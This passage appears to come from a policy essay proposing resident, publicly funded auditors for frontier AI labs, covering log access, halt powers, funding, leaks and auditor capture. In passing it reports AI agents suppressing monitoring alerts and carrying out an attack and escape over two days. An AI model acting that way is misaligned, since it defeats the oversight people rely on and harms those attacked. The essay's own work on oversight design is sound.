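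An auditor's access matters most for frontier-level risk, because an auditor who saw only released products would have missed the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A resident auditor would need to see unreleased models, the test environments they run in, and records of internal use. They should also have a separate copy of the logs, since OpenAI's agents have been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

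A monitor who is on site every day can also respond sooner. According to California, the July attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. If the agents acted at a steady pace and a monitor had noticed after eight hours and had them stopped, they would have taken about 2,300 actions. An assessor who visits every two years would have arrived, on average, a year after the attack.

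Access to logs is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret them. An accounting firm with a checklist might not have found the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI in October. Few people can do this work, and frontier developers pay them extremely well. Twenty auditors at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The companies could easily afford that, but a state fund would have to pay salaries far above a civil servant's.

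Whether auditors should have the power to stop work is more debatable. Nuclear inspectors generally can't shut down a reactor themselves; they alert the Commission, which can. An AI auditor who had to go through an attorney general and a judge would be far too slow to stop an escape that takes two days. But an auditor with an unlimited veto might use it too often, since people will blame the auditor for a disaster but hardly notice when a veto stops a good experiment.

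A limited power would avoid most of this trouble. The auditor could halt a particular experiment for, say, 72 hours, and only a regulator or a court could extend the halt. A mistaken stop would delay one team's work by a few days. The company could still stop anything itself, and would probably do so before the auditor had to.

Independent pay for auditors has the best evidence behind it. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had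 other engineers recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Random assignment makes this evidence more convincing than almost all the evidence on corporate monitors. It only partly supports Anthropic's idea of a fund, because the experiment changed several things at once. Much of the benefit might disappear if a developer could still choose its auditors and the state only passed on the money. The rechecks also relied on measuring smoke from a chimney a second time, and nobody can yet measure the safety of an AI experiment so simply.

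### Leaks and capture

Each auditor is another person who could leak secrets or steal a model, and developers can object to audits for that reason. A foreign intelligence service that has failed to recruit an engineer might try to recruit an auditor instead. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its own computers, inside its offices, with permission to run models and read logs but not to copy the weights. If 1,000 employees already have the same access, 20 carefully vetted auditors increase the number of people who could betray the company by about 2%. Auditors may also improve security on balance if they find weaknesses that a thief could use.

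Trade secrets are harder to protect, since an auditor who learns a new training method will still know it after moving to a competitor. Barring auditors from working for another developer for a year or two would help, but it would make recruiting them even harder.

The second objection is capture, meaning that auditors gradually come to see things the company's way. They eat lunch with the engineers, depend on them for explanations, and may hope to work there one day. The problem is worse when the company pays the auditors directly. In 2014 PwC paid $25 million to settle claims by New York's financial regulator that it had given in to pressure from a client, a Japanese bank, and watered down a report on the bank's dealings with sanctioned countries.

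Paying auditors from a public fund removes the threat that the company they inspect will fire them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be tough. The US bank regulator that oversaw Wells Fargo stationed examiners at the bank. In 2010 they learned of about 700 internal complaints about sales practices and did not follow up properly, according to the regulator's own 2017 review. Employees went on to open millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized.

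The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with capture partly by limiting an inspector's stay at one plant, normally to seven years. That is too long in AI, where a team's methods can change completely within a year. But frequent rotation between developers would spread trade secrets, and each new auditor would need months to understand the systems. A state could instead keep the same auditors in place and send a second team to recheck a sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could also have the company's security staff secretly plant a known flaw in a test environment and see whether the auditors report it.
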